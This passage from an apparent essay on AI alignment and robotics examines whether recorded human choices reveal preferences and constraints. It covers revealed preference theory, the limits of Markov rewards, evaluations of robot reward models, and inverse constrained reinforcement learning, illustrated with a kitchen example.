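| One apple | Takes nothing | Prefers nothing to the last apple | May want the apple, but the norm rules it out |
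| Two apples | Takes one | Prefers one of two apples to nothing | Prefers an apple to nothing |

The difference would matter to a host, who should leave the last apple in the basket if the guest would rather not have it, but offer it if only good manners are stopping the guest.

Both repairs also need information from outside the choices. Someone has to list the forbidden choices or decide which differences between options count. If an observer instead treated every option on every menu as unique, no two menus would share an option, and no set of choices could be inconsistent. Adding a distinction whenever a choice looks odd has the same result. Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general version of the finer description, in which the analyst specifies when choosing x from one menu is indistinguishable from choosing it from another. They accept that this restores consistency but does not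 refute Sen's point, because we can't judge whether the conditions are reasonable without asking about the person's motives.

A developer using IRL might reply that R(s, a, s′) can already penalise taking the last apple, because the number of apples is part of the state. This again relies on a finer description, which works if somebody thought to include the apples. Alice's promise is harder to include, because nothing in the kitchen today shows what she told her flatmate last week. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that reward functions can't easily express a desire to keep a promise, since the current state would have to contain all the relevant history.

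### Beliefs, and the case for studying only choices

The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman and others argue that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably predict her next meal badly. Evans and colleagues, who model people with false beliefs, treat this as a practical problem of inference, but the philosophers are making a claim about what preferences are. If preferences were simply choices, knowing what Sam chose would be enough to know what she prefers, but we also need to know what she thought she was eating.

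The boldest defence of studying only choices is by Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argue that economists' data consist of choices, so the content of an economic theory is what it implies about choices. If evidence from psychology or brain scans suggests a new theory, either the theory predicts different choices, in which case economists can test it on choices, or it doesn't, in which case the change is empty. This is a good argument against adding psychological detail that does no work. It is weaker as a reason to ignore other evidence. A blog post on the essay's anniversary, *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), gives an example from finance, where the standard formula for the price of an asset is

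p = E[mx]

Here m depends on investors' preferences and x on their expectations. Price data alone can't show which of the two has changed, but a survey of investors' expectations might, and it might also help predict the next price. Schipper (2010), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, goes further and argues that standard economics already has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

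Gul and Pesendorfer also object to economists who judge people's welfare by anything other than their choices. They call this a form of social activism, in which the analyst recommends that people change their preferences or that someone in authority intervene. Their objection matters for household robots, because a robot designed to look beyond Alice's choices for her real values could end up overruling her.

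Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) makes a more modest case. She accepts that economists need to know people's beliefs, but only to describe the options. As Beck explains her proposal, the description has to match what the person believes about the options and include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. Under this proposal, Sam chose "what she took to be avocado cream", and a preference can still be a pattern in choices.

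Thoma also gives a reason to think that the preferences in economic models aren't states of mind. Someone drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one ranking, an economist needs options such as "tea before an important meeting". But the drinker needn't have thought about meetings on the first day, so it is odd to say that this detailed ranking was in her mind. Thoma still allows that people have deeper attitudes, and argues in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that we infer them indirectly from patterns of choice.

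Beck replies that the beliefs in Thoma's proposal reintroduce motives. The description of the tea should include the meeting but not the colour of the cup, because the person cares about staying calm and doesn't care about the colour. Dietrich and List (2015), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, prefer to treat preferences as real but unobserved, like electrons. On their view, choices are evidence of preferences, so other evidence can count too. This view seems to suit recordings better, because the observer often doesn't know what the options were.

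### One ranking with several jobs

Sen's other main objection is about motives. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) explains that his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* depends on distinguishing self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If Alice avoids the rug because she likes it clean, she acts from self-interest. If stains upset her flatmate and the flatmate's distress upsets her, she acts from sympathy. If neither bothers her but she keeps her promise anyway, she acts from commitment.

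A defender of revealed preference can answer that these motives eventually lead to different choices. If the flatmate releases Alice from her promise, she will start crossing the rug only if the promise was her reason for avoiding it. This reply is fair, but it answers only part of the objection. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Sen complains that economists expect one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices.

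Suppose Alice always gives her flatmate the last portion of pasta. An observer who had seen her in every possible situation could correctly rank "flatmate eats it" above "Alice eats it". The observer could use this ranking to predict what she does with the next portion, but not to tell whether she had gone hungry.

Hausman answers Sen differently. He thinks that preferences in economics are total comparative evaluations, which include everything a person considers relevant to a choice, such as promises. Beck notes that nobody can then choose against their preferences. But on this view, we can no longer infer what is good for a person from what they prefer.

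### Whether preferences are the right target for a machine

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply these arguments to AI systems that learn from behaviour. They call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another without including the reasons. People's reasons involve richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, and someone who doesn't know those reasons will struggle to predict what a person would endorse in a new situation. An observer who knows only that Alice prefers the detour can't tell what she would want if her flatmate moved out.

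Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. In their example, the weighing can fail when someone must choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither option is better, without thinking them equally good. They must still choose one, and an observer who reads that choice as a ranking will infer a preference that doesn't exist.

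In principle, software could work backwards through these stages from recorded decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about the concepts behind them. They are more hopeful that software can account for people's mistakes. If it assumes that people use their limited time and thought sensibly, it may be able to avoid the perverse combinations of planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. This is also an assumption about people, not something learned from the footage, but it is more specific than a preference for simple explanations.

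They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. They think that learning a reward function still suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They present the paper as a broad research agenda rather than a decisive argument. An assistant that followed such standards would still have to infer a lot. In Alice's kitchen, it would need to find out whether she minds drips on the rug, and whether she meant her promise to go round it to bind the assistant too.

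## Whether a final result shows how people want a task done

An assistant that knows only that Alice wants her pasta drained still has to get the pot to the sink somehow. If it learned her objective from how clips end, it has no reason to prefer one way of doing this to another. Suppose a reward r gives a number to each final state and nothing else counts. The worth of a trajectory ξ that ends in state s_T is then

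G(ξ) = r(s_T)

so any two trajectories with the same ending are worth the same, whatever numbers r contains. This is same-ending equivalence.

Two versions of Alice's clip could both end with pasta in the colander and a dry counter. In the first, she walks round the rug, waits for her flatmate to move away from the sink, and pours slowly. In the second, she crosses the rug with water slopping over the rim of the boiling pot, reaches past her flatmate with it, and bangs it against the tap.

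| What differs in the hurried version | Does the last frame show it? | Is it part of the complete final state? |
|---|---|---|
| Water on the rug | No, the rug is out of shot | Yes, until it dries |
| Boiling water near the flatmate | No | No |
| The pot hitting the tap | No | Only if something chipped |
| Six seconds saved | No | Only if the state includes a clock |
| Not waiting for the flatmate to move | No | Only in the flatmate's memory |

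A developer could avoid the problem by including the whole history in the final state, but then a picture of the ending would no longer be enough to identify that state.

Defenders of the outcome view can reply that carelessness tends to spoil outcomes, so a robot trained over many attempts will learn to be careful. This is partly right, but discounting also makes a quick route worth more. With the earlier numbers, crossing the rug is worth 6.6 and the detour 6.0. If Alice dropped the pot in one crossing out of 50 and never on the detour, crossing would still be worth 6.5. The reward would favour the detour only if she lost the pasta in at least about one crossing out of ten. It would also count only the lost pasta, even if the spill scalded a flatmate.

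### What a reward on each step can and can't express

Most of these differences are easy to express if the reward can depend on every step. A developer could subtract from the reward for each drip on the rug, each second, each hard knock, and each moment that boiling water is within half a metre of a person. These penalties can be calculated from the current step alone, provided the state includes the relevant facts.

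Some preferences about how a task is done depend on how its steps fit together. Suppose Ben and Cara stay with Alice on Monday and Tuesday nights. She doesn't mind which of them she serves first on Monday, as long as she serves the other first on Tuesday. Let m be the reward for Monday's choice and t the reward for Tuesday's, with any discount already included.

| First on Monday | First on Tuesday | Total reward |
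|---|---|---|
| Ben | Cara | m(Ben) + t(Cara) |
| Cara | Ben | m(Cara) + t(Ben) |
| Ben | Ben | m(Ben) + t(Ben) |
| Cara | Cara | m(Cara) + t(Cara) |

The two fair plans together contain the same four terms as the two unfair ones, so the two pairs have equal totals. Therefore, no choice of numbers can make both fair plans better than both unfair plans.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of failure can occur whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. A Markov reward depends on the current step and not on what came before. One of the paper's examples is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the current position.

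The ranking of trajectories is closest to what people mean by manner, because it can specify how to reach a goal as well as which goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps, or else getting to a subgoal in under twenty. They also provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward.

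Part of this result is harmless. One of their inexpressible tasks requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches, a case that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses. A reward can't rank one policy above another if they differ only in that state, but the agent would behave the same way under both.

A reward can express turn-taking if Tuesday's state includes who went first on Monday. But somebody has to know that this fact matters, as with Alice's promise to her flatmate, and keeping the entire history quickly becomes unmanageable. A reward may also no longer express the task when the robot moves to a new environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments even if no single reward expresses it in both. So a step-by-step reward can capture much of what Alice cares about on the way to the sink, but a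 developer can't assume that it captures everything.

### Whether reward models notice bad manners

Many reward models take the video up to the current moment as input, so they can in principle account for an earlier spill. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

People care about how a task is done as well as the result. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators at seven universities to set tasks for real robots and compare two policies at a time without knowing which was which. The evaluators scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how far the robot got, chose the attempt they preferred, and explained why. They regularly gave two attempts the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved more swiftly or confidently. Equal scores don't guarantee identical final states, but these preferences are hard to explain if the evaluators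 cared only about results.

Software can judge some of this from video. For *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts graded recordings of robots on completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether general vision-language models could find faults in attempts that reached their goals. Their 175 videos, mostly of people using a grabber tool that looks like a robot's gripper, included faults such as handing someone scissors point first and forcing a cabinet door open. GPT-4V found 69% of the faults that people had marked, but only 62% of its criticisms were valid, mainly because it described events that hadn't happened. When the researchers told it which of those events had occurred, over 98% of its remaining criticisms were valid.

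Finding faults on request is different from giving a reward that a robot can learn from. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with the human judgements from RoboArena:

- ReWind learns from the timing of successful robot demonstrations and from artificially altered copies of them.
- GVL, the method that scores shuffled frames, used GPT-5 as its vision-language model.
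- Dopamine is a vision-language model that its developers fine-tuned to predict progress, and it also receives an image of the goal.

The researchers used 723 tasks with two to six attempts at each. They added up a model's scores over each attempt, then checked how often the totals ranked a pair of attempts as the human evaluator did. Guessing would match the evaluator half the time.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Share of pairs in the human order |
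|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 427 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Turning objects to a new position | 68 | low to mid 0.6 range |
| Pouring | 30 | low to mid 0.6 range |
| Using tools | 47 | 0.52 to 0.62 |

These figures show that the models judge harder tasks badly, but they don't separate how a robot did a task from how much of it the robot completed. Tian and colleagues took the human ranking from the evaluators' scores, which mostly measure completion, and left out pairs with equal scores. This excluded the most informative cases for same-ending equivalence, where both robots got equally far and the evaluator still preferred one. Some of the errors on tool use may be errors about the outcome.

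Two individual videos are more direct evidence. In one, from the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, yet all three models gave high rewards. In the other, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising. The first case is especially worrying because avoiding the bowl was an explicit part of the instruction. GVL was also prompted to give low scores to unsafe or unwanted behaviour.

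That prompt may have contributed to the problem, because it instructed GPT-5 to judge each frame independently. A collision might be visible in only one or two frames, and a later frame of the lid on the table could look like ordinary progress. Shuffling the frames also makes it harder for the model to account for an earlier mistake when judging later frames.

### What examples of failure add

Tian and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data, since robotics datasets mostly keep successes. To test this, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt in three forms. Written descriptions of common failures at a task made little or no difference. Videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where the mistakes were obvious, such as grabbing the wrong object. Scores for every moment of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about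 10%, even on pouring and tool use. In one case, GVL detected that the robot had dropped a wiper only when the prompt included a scored failure.

The researchers didn't have human scores for every moment, so they asked GVL to score the same pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference and used the scores for the less-preferred attempt as the example. This makes clever use of a little human judgement, but the examples of failure came from the same tasks that the researchers tested, so the results don't show that a model would learn to be careful in general.

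One of four objections Tian and colleagues consider to their explanation is that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents online. They reply that such footage doesn't teach a model which robot behaviours people would penalise. The failure of written descriptions partly supports this reply, because GPT-5 presumably understood the words but couldn't reliably match them to what the robot did.

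Another objection is that the models lack sound, touch and force. Tian and colleagues answer that people judge the same behaviour accurately without those signals. But the RoboArena evaluators ran the robots themselves and may have heard a knock or seen something the cameras missed, which weakens this reply. Still, the spilled nuts were visible on video, so missing senses can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues add that many models process widely spaced frames or short clips, which can miss an unstable grip or the start of a bad contact.

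Other critics would rather make models report their uncertainty than collect dangerous failures. Tian and colleagues respond that training a model only on good behaviour gives little basis for estimating how often it will rate bad behaviour as good. The remaining proposal is to replace learned rewards with explicit rules in a formal language. Such rules are easier to check, and some formal languages can express requirements about a whole sequence, which Markov rewards can't always express. Tian and colleagues doubt that anyone can write enough rules for an ordinary home, but they expect rules and learned rewards to work well together.

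### Mistakes that leave the ending unchanged

A better test would compare attempts that all succeed. Wang and colleagues, whose labels decrease in value when a robot makes a mistake, built a dataset that comes close to allowing this comparison. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in all, of one type of robot handling parcels or scanning medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an object or closing its gripper on nothing, and then recovers. Every recording ends in success, so labels based only on the outcome would all be the same.

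The dataset also exposes a flaw in value-order correlation, the usual test of whether scores follow the order of the frames. If a robot drops a bottle, a good model should lower its score, but the test penalises any decrease. Wang and colleagues instead compare the scores with their own labels. On the bottle task, their model's scores differed from the labels by an average of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.035 for an earlier model called SARM. SARM had a slightly higher value-order correlation, at 0.978 against 0.959. These differences are small, and only 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes. The parcel test had just one mistake in 196 recordings, so it provides almost no evidence about how the models score mistakes.

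The labels also limit what the benchmark can measure. Suppose the carrying stage of Alice's clip lasts ten seconds and is worth 0.5, so the label rises by 0.05 per second. Alice spills water from second 4 to second 6. Wang and colleagues' rule would lower the label from 0.20 to 0.10 during the spill, then raise it by 0.10 per second so that it still reached 0.5 at second 10. A robot rewarded for changes in this label would get the same total reward with or without the spill. The rule treats a mistake as lost progress that the robot can make up, which is reasonable if it drops a bottle and picks it up undamaged, but wrong if it wets a rug or frightens a flatmate.

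Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, score manner more directly. They look for things that successful demonstrations keep nearly constant, such as the alignment of a peg with its hole, and treat those as requirements. If such a quantity has an average μ and a standard deviation σ at some stage of the task, a robot that produces the value x pays a cost of

c = max(|x − μ|/σ − z₀, 0)

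where z₀ is a tolerance that covers 95% of the measured variation in the demonstrations. The quality score is exp(−c̄/2), where c̄ is the average cost over the attempt, and a failed attempt scores 0. Suppose people who carry pots keep them level to within a standard deviation of 2°, and z₀ is 2. A robot that tilts the pot by 10° throughout has a cost of 3 and a quality score of 0.22, even if the pasta ends up in the colander. The height of the pot might vary a lot between people, in which case the robot could choose any height.

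Across seven simulated tasks, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human judgements. Among successful attempts alone the correlation was 0.61, which was better than the alternatives that Genua and colleagues tried. The second figure is the better evidence that software can learn about manner from demonstrations, because the first also partly reflects how well the scores separate successes from failures. The method covers only the positions and angles of rigid objects, so it could detect a tilted pot but not rudeness. The demonstrations also came from scripts, and the researchers had deliberately varied the movements that didn't matter, whereas people may all do something the same way without caring about it.

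Even a set of efficient successes can be misleading. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a robot policy whose successful attempts were efficient, apparently because it rarely recovered once something went wrong. Its less efficient attempts failed, so a comparison of successes excluded them.

### Whether people want a robot to do things their way

The argument so far has assumed that people want a task done the way they were recorded doing it. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. They later returned as passengers and rated four styles of automated driving: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering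 to disguise it.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, such as leaving more distance to other cars. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. The average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test appears to have counted each student's ratings on four tasks as separate evidence, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The effect was clear on only two of the four tasks. On another, several students had left so much room when driving that they preferred a less cautious style as passengers. One of them complained that the car left more room than they would have, though it was repeating their own driving.

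The students also often misjudged their own driving. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. If a developer had asked them what they wanted, many would have said "drive like me", but a car that did so would often have disappointed them.

The study was small, the simulator didn't move, and the students could choose only among four styles. Later work supports the general point but not the claim that everyone wants more caution. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most people preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, but some preferred a car that drove as they did.

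One explanation is that drivers don't drive as they would like to, perhaps out of impatience or habit. Another is that being a passenger is a different experience. Basu and colleagues note earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. In that case, recordings of people driving could be a good guide to what they want when they drive, but wouldn't show how much they dislike risks that someone else takes. Better inference from the same recordings wouldn't help, because they show the person only in the driver's seat.

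The same could be true in the kitchen. Alice may carry a full pot quickly because she can feel the water start to move and trusts herself to stop. She might want a robot to go at half the speed, or to stay away from her flatmate. She might also be happy to let it cross the rug if its grip is steadier than hers.

The outcome view is therefore most reliable for tasks like putting a cup on a shelf, where a careless attempt usually breaks the cup or leaves it in the wrong place and there is little else to harm. It is also safer when a robot mostly copies human movements and uses the outcome only to choose among them, because the robot will probably pick up some of the care people take. Guan and colleagues warn that training aimed only at goals encourages shortcuts, so the view is much riskier when a robot is free to invent its own methods. It fails for tasks that involve boiling water, sharp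 tools or people nearby, because the worst ways of doing them can end in the same state as the best. For those tasks, a developer needs evidence about how the work is done, and about how Alice reacts when a robot carries the pot.

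## Whether what people never do shows what they are avoiding

In ten clips of Alice draining pasta, she never carries the pot across the rug. Careful people prevent most spills and collisions, so recordings of them rarely show the accidents they are avoiding. A robot that learns from these recordings has to work out what to avoid from what the people don't do.

### How absence becomes evidence

Suppose Alice doesn't mind crossing the rug, and 30% of the sensible routes from the stove to the sink cross it. The chance that a single clip shows no crossing is 0.7, so the chance that ten clips show none is

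0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

An observer who started with even odds that something keeps her off the rug would now be about 97% sure of it. If only 1% of sensible routes cross the rug, the chance of ten clips without a crossing is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. The observer would then be only 53% sure, and would need about 355 clips without a crossing to reach 97%. For the same reason, the observer could learn nothing about whether Alice cared about the vase, because it was never on her route.

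The calculation treats every clip as an independent choice. If Alice picked a route years ago and has followed it out of habit since, ten clips provide little more evidence than one, and the chance of seeing no crossing is closer to 0.7 than to 0.03. The observer also needs to know where she is going, because the sensible routes to the sink may differ from those to the bin.

### Finding the likeliest constraint

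*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm takes the person's goal as known, such as reaching the sink by a short route, and looks for constraints that would explain why their behaviour differs from what the goal alone predicts.

The first step is to calculate how likely each trajectory ξ would be without any extra constraints. Scobee and Sastry apply the Boltzmann model to whole trajectories:

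P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Here R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. A constraint C makes some trajectories impossible and so removes their terms from Z. The probability of N demonstrations is then

P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)ᴺ

as long as no demonstration breaks the constraint. If one does, the probability is 0.

The numerator doesn't depend on C, so the best constraint makes Z(C) as small as possible. It rules out as much of the person's expected behavior as possible without ruling out anything they did. If a ban on the rug removes 30% of the probability, it makes ten clips without a crossing about 35 times as likely. A ban on a place that only 1% of routes enter makes them 1.1 times as likely.

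By this measure, the best explanation would be a ban on every patch of floor that Alice didn't step on. Scobee and Sastry avoid this trivial answer by considering only constraints that cover a single place, action or feature. Their algorithm adds the constraint that rules out the most probability, recalculates the expected routes and repeats. It stops when the next constraint would improve the match between expected and observed routes by less than a set threshold. With the threshold in their main tests, each new constraint has to rule out roughly 10% of the remaining probability. At that setting, the algorithm would never ban a rug that 1% of expected routes cross, however many clips it had.

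They tested the method on a simulated grid of 81 squares, where agents travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right under hidden constraints. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints on places, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right would rarely have made that move even without the ban.

One study used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. An algorithm learned a reward from walks across the empty floor, then looked for places that people had started to avoid. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were free.

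This is useful evidence that the method works on real people, but the conditions were favourable because recordings of the empty floor showed how people walked when nothing was in the way. Few developers have footage of a kitchen from before the rug was there. The method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If Alice runs across the rug once to answer the phone, the algorithm can no longer forbid crossing it.

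### Four explanations for the same absence

Even when an absence is surprising, it doesn't show why Alice stays off the rug.

| Explanation | Example | When she would cross |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing is forbidden | She promised her flatmate not to | When the flatmate releases her from the promise |
| She dislikes crossing | She minds drips | When going round is enough trouble |
| Crossing is impossible | A stair gate blocks the way | When someone opens the gate |
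| She has had no occasion to cross | The rug is in a corner she never passes | On the first errand that takes her that way |

The probability calculation mainly helps with the last row. Scobee and Sastry deliberately define constraints to include both what is forbidden and what is impossible. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. Predicting that car's behavior doesn't require separating the two. But a car with a more powerful engine should still obey the speed limit, while it need not keep its acceleration below 4 m/s².

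Telling a ban from a strong dislike can be just as hard. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a short route is worth 10 and a longer one is worth 9. If someone always takes the longer route, the short one may include a banned section or a penalty greater than 1. In the table, the penalty is 1.5, and the person then moves to a new setting where the longer route is worth only 8.

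| | Value of short route | Value of longer route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, original setting | not allowed | 9 | Longer |
| Penalty, original setting | 8.5 | 9 | Longer |
| Ban, new setting | not allowed | 8 | Longer |
| Penalty, new setting | 8.5 | 8 | Short |

A robot that learned the ban would keep going round, while one that learned the penalty would start to cross. The ban would be the better guide if Alice had promised not to cross, and the penalty would be better if she wanted to avoid drips.

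Her mistakes could help distinguish a penalty from a ban. Suppose, as in the first calculation about her route, that crossing the rug is worth 6.6 to her before any penalty and the detour is worth 6.0. With β at 1, a penalty of 3 for crossing would still lead her to cross on about 9% of trips, so ten clips without a crossing would favour a ban by about 2.5 to 1. With a penalty of 10, she would cross less than once in 10,000 trips, which no realistic collection of clips could distinguish from a ban.

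Some limits allow a certain amount of what they restrict. The usual way to represent them is a constrained Markov decision process, which gives each step a cost c as well as a reward r, and sets a limit ε on the expected total cost:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

If costs are never negative and ε is 0, every step with a positive cost is forbidden. A higher ε allows some of these steps. Suppose Alice's flatmate tolerates her crossing the rug on one trip in four. If crossing saves time, Alice's best policy is to cross on exactly a quarter of her trips.

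In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that ordinary IRL can fail with limits like this. A penalty can make a mixture of the two routes the best policy only if it makes them exactly equal in value, but then crossing on every trip would be just as good. They also prove that a single penalty may not work for two tasks. If crossing saves Alice 0.6 when she carries pasta and 2 when she carries soup, the penalty would have to be 0.6 for pasta and 2 for soup, even though the flatmate's limit is the same.

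### Learning from several tasks

An observer can narrow down the explanations for where Alice doesn't walk by watching her do different tasks in the same kitchen. Clips of her draining pasta don't show whether she is avoiding the floor by the fridge, because she has no reason to go there. When she fetches the milk, she walks across it freely. If she also stays off the rug when fetching milk, laying the table and taking out the rubbish, it is much less likely that she just had no reason to cross it.

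In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use this idea to learn limits that apply to every task. In their example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their software alternates between finding the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint and looking for a constraint that penalises this policy as much as possible compared with the demonstrator's. The resulting constraint penalises high-reward behaviour that the demonstrator could have chosen but didn't. With several tasks, the same constraint has to fit all of them.

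One test of the method used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so counted as a violation. The software received demonstrations of ten tasks with different combinations of start and goal, and had to infer where the walls were. When it learned from one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and combining the ten results didn't work either. When it learned from all ten tasks together, it recovered roughly the right maze.

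This is good evidence for using varied tasks, although the demonstrations came from software that already had the walls' locations. Recovering the constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues' proof that this is possible requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are combinations of state and action, so the earlier kitchen, with 1,000 states and five actions, would need 5,000. Each policy must also go exactly as far as the constraint allows. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal, and show that far fewer tasks are enough to learn a constraint that is safe on average for new tasks of the same kind.

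Kim and colleagues assume that the software knows the reward for each task. Lindner and colleagues' method doesn't need it. Instead, it uses the fact that any mixture of acceptable policies is acceptable when the limits apply to average costs. Suppose that Alice carries a boiling pot within half a metre of her flatmate for 2 seconds in one recording and 6 seconds in another. If averages of 2 and 6 are both within the limit, so is an average of 4. The method describes each demonstrated policy πᵢ by its feature totals, f(πᵢ), and permits a new policy π only if

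f(π) = Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ)

where the weights λᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of policies a robot can be sure are safe without further assumptions. The method avoids everything outside the set as a precaution, without concluding that Alice objects to it.

In a driving simulator, the method learned limits from computer-generated demonstrations of left and right turns at a junction, and was then tested on driving straight ahead. It drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. When the method couldn't find a permitted policy, the car stopped before the junction. Policies learned with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

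Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixtures of old behaviour can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. The driving test partly answers this, since going straight was a new task. Still, the method depends on a good list of features and on demonstrations that are all safe. A robot could also accept some risk in exchange for better performance. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) proposes a method that scores each action by combining its expected reward with an estimate of its safety.

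### Using better routes that nobody took

Recordings of careful people contain no examples of what goes wrong, and collecting them by letting a robot experiment with, say, boiling water would be dangerous. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes a way to generate the missing examples. Software samples trajectories that would have met the demonstrator's objective better than the one they took. If the demonstrator was doing as well as the constraints allowed, each of these better trajectories must break a constraint somewhere. The software can then rule out the parts that safe demonstrations also passed through, which narrows down where the violation occurs.

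This requires knowing how the world responds to each action. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes that requirement by learning a model of the world from the safe demonstrations. The software takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions, and uses the model to predict what would have happened. It also estimates how much reward the demonstrator could still have earned afterwards, so that it doesn't favor changes that gain reward at first but lose more later. If the altered version has the higher total, the software treats it as an example of breaking the constraint.

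They compared the method with ICSDICE, which also learned from recordings that could contain violations. In four simulated mazes, they measured how closely the learned constraints matched the true ones by dividing the area both ruled out by the area either ruled out. The average was 0.71 for their method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, policies trained with their constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations. A four-legged robot, for example, broke its constraint on 15 of every 1,000 steps instead of 82, and earned slightly more reward. This is a large improvement, especially with less data, but 15 violations would still be too many if each could cause serious harm, such as by spilling boiling water.

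The method also assumes that demonstrators act close to optimally and that the software knows the reward. Both assumptions are hard to meet with video of people at home. If Alice goes the long way because she is talking to her flatmate, the shorter route looks like a better option she refused, and the software will infer a limit that doesn't exist. However, when Kim and colleagues added random errors to the demonstrators' actions, the robot still learned to be as safe as the demonstrators and to earn more reward, although the software no longer recovered the exact constraint.

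### Limits outside the frame

Recordings often don't show why someone avoided something. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021), which extends Scobee and Sastry's method to neural networks, illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is on the shortest route to the goal, but there is a lion on it. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. The learner's simulator has no lion, but the learner can still conclude that the lower bridge is best avoided for some unknown reason.

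That conclusion is enough as long as the lion stays where it is. If the lion moves to the upper bridge, a robot following the learned constraint will go straight to the lion. Ordinary homes and workplaces have many limits that, like this one, depend on circumstances that can change.

- Alice never uses the blender in clips from the early afternoon, because a child is asleep next door. The limit depends on the child, but a learner that sees only the kitchen may ban the blender altogether.
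- She never uses the tap on the left, because it is broken. A robot that treats this as a preference will keep avoiding the tap after a plumber has fixed it.
- At work, she never carries a pot down the back stairs, because her employer has a rule against it. A robot in the same workplace should probably follow the rule, but it says nothing about how she feels about stairs at home.

Footage from more people helps with some of these cases. If one person never uses the left-hand tap because it is broken, recordings of other people using theirs would make a general ban on left-hand taps look unlikely. But if everyone at a company follows the same rule, adding more of its staff to the dataset will only make the rule look more universal.

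Limits can also depend on circumstances that are partly visible. Liu and colleagues' survey describes drivers joining a motorway, who need a larger gap in bad weather and fast traffic. A learner that averages over conditions could settle on a gap too small for rain and needlessly large for slow traffic.

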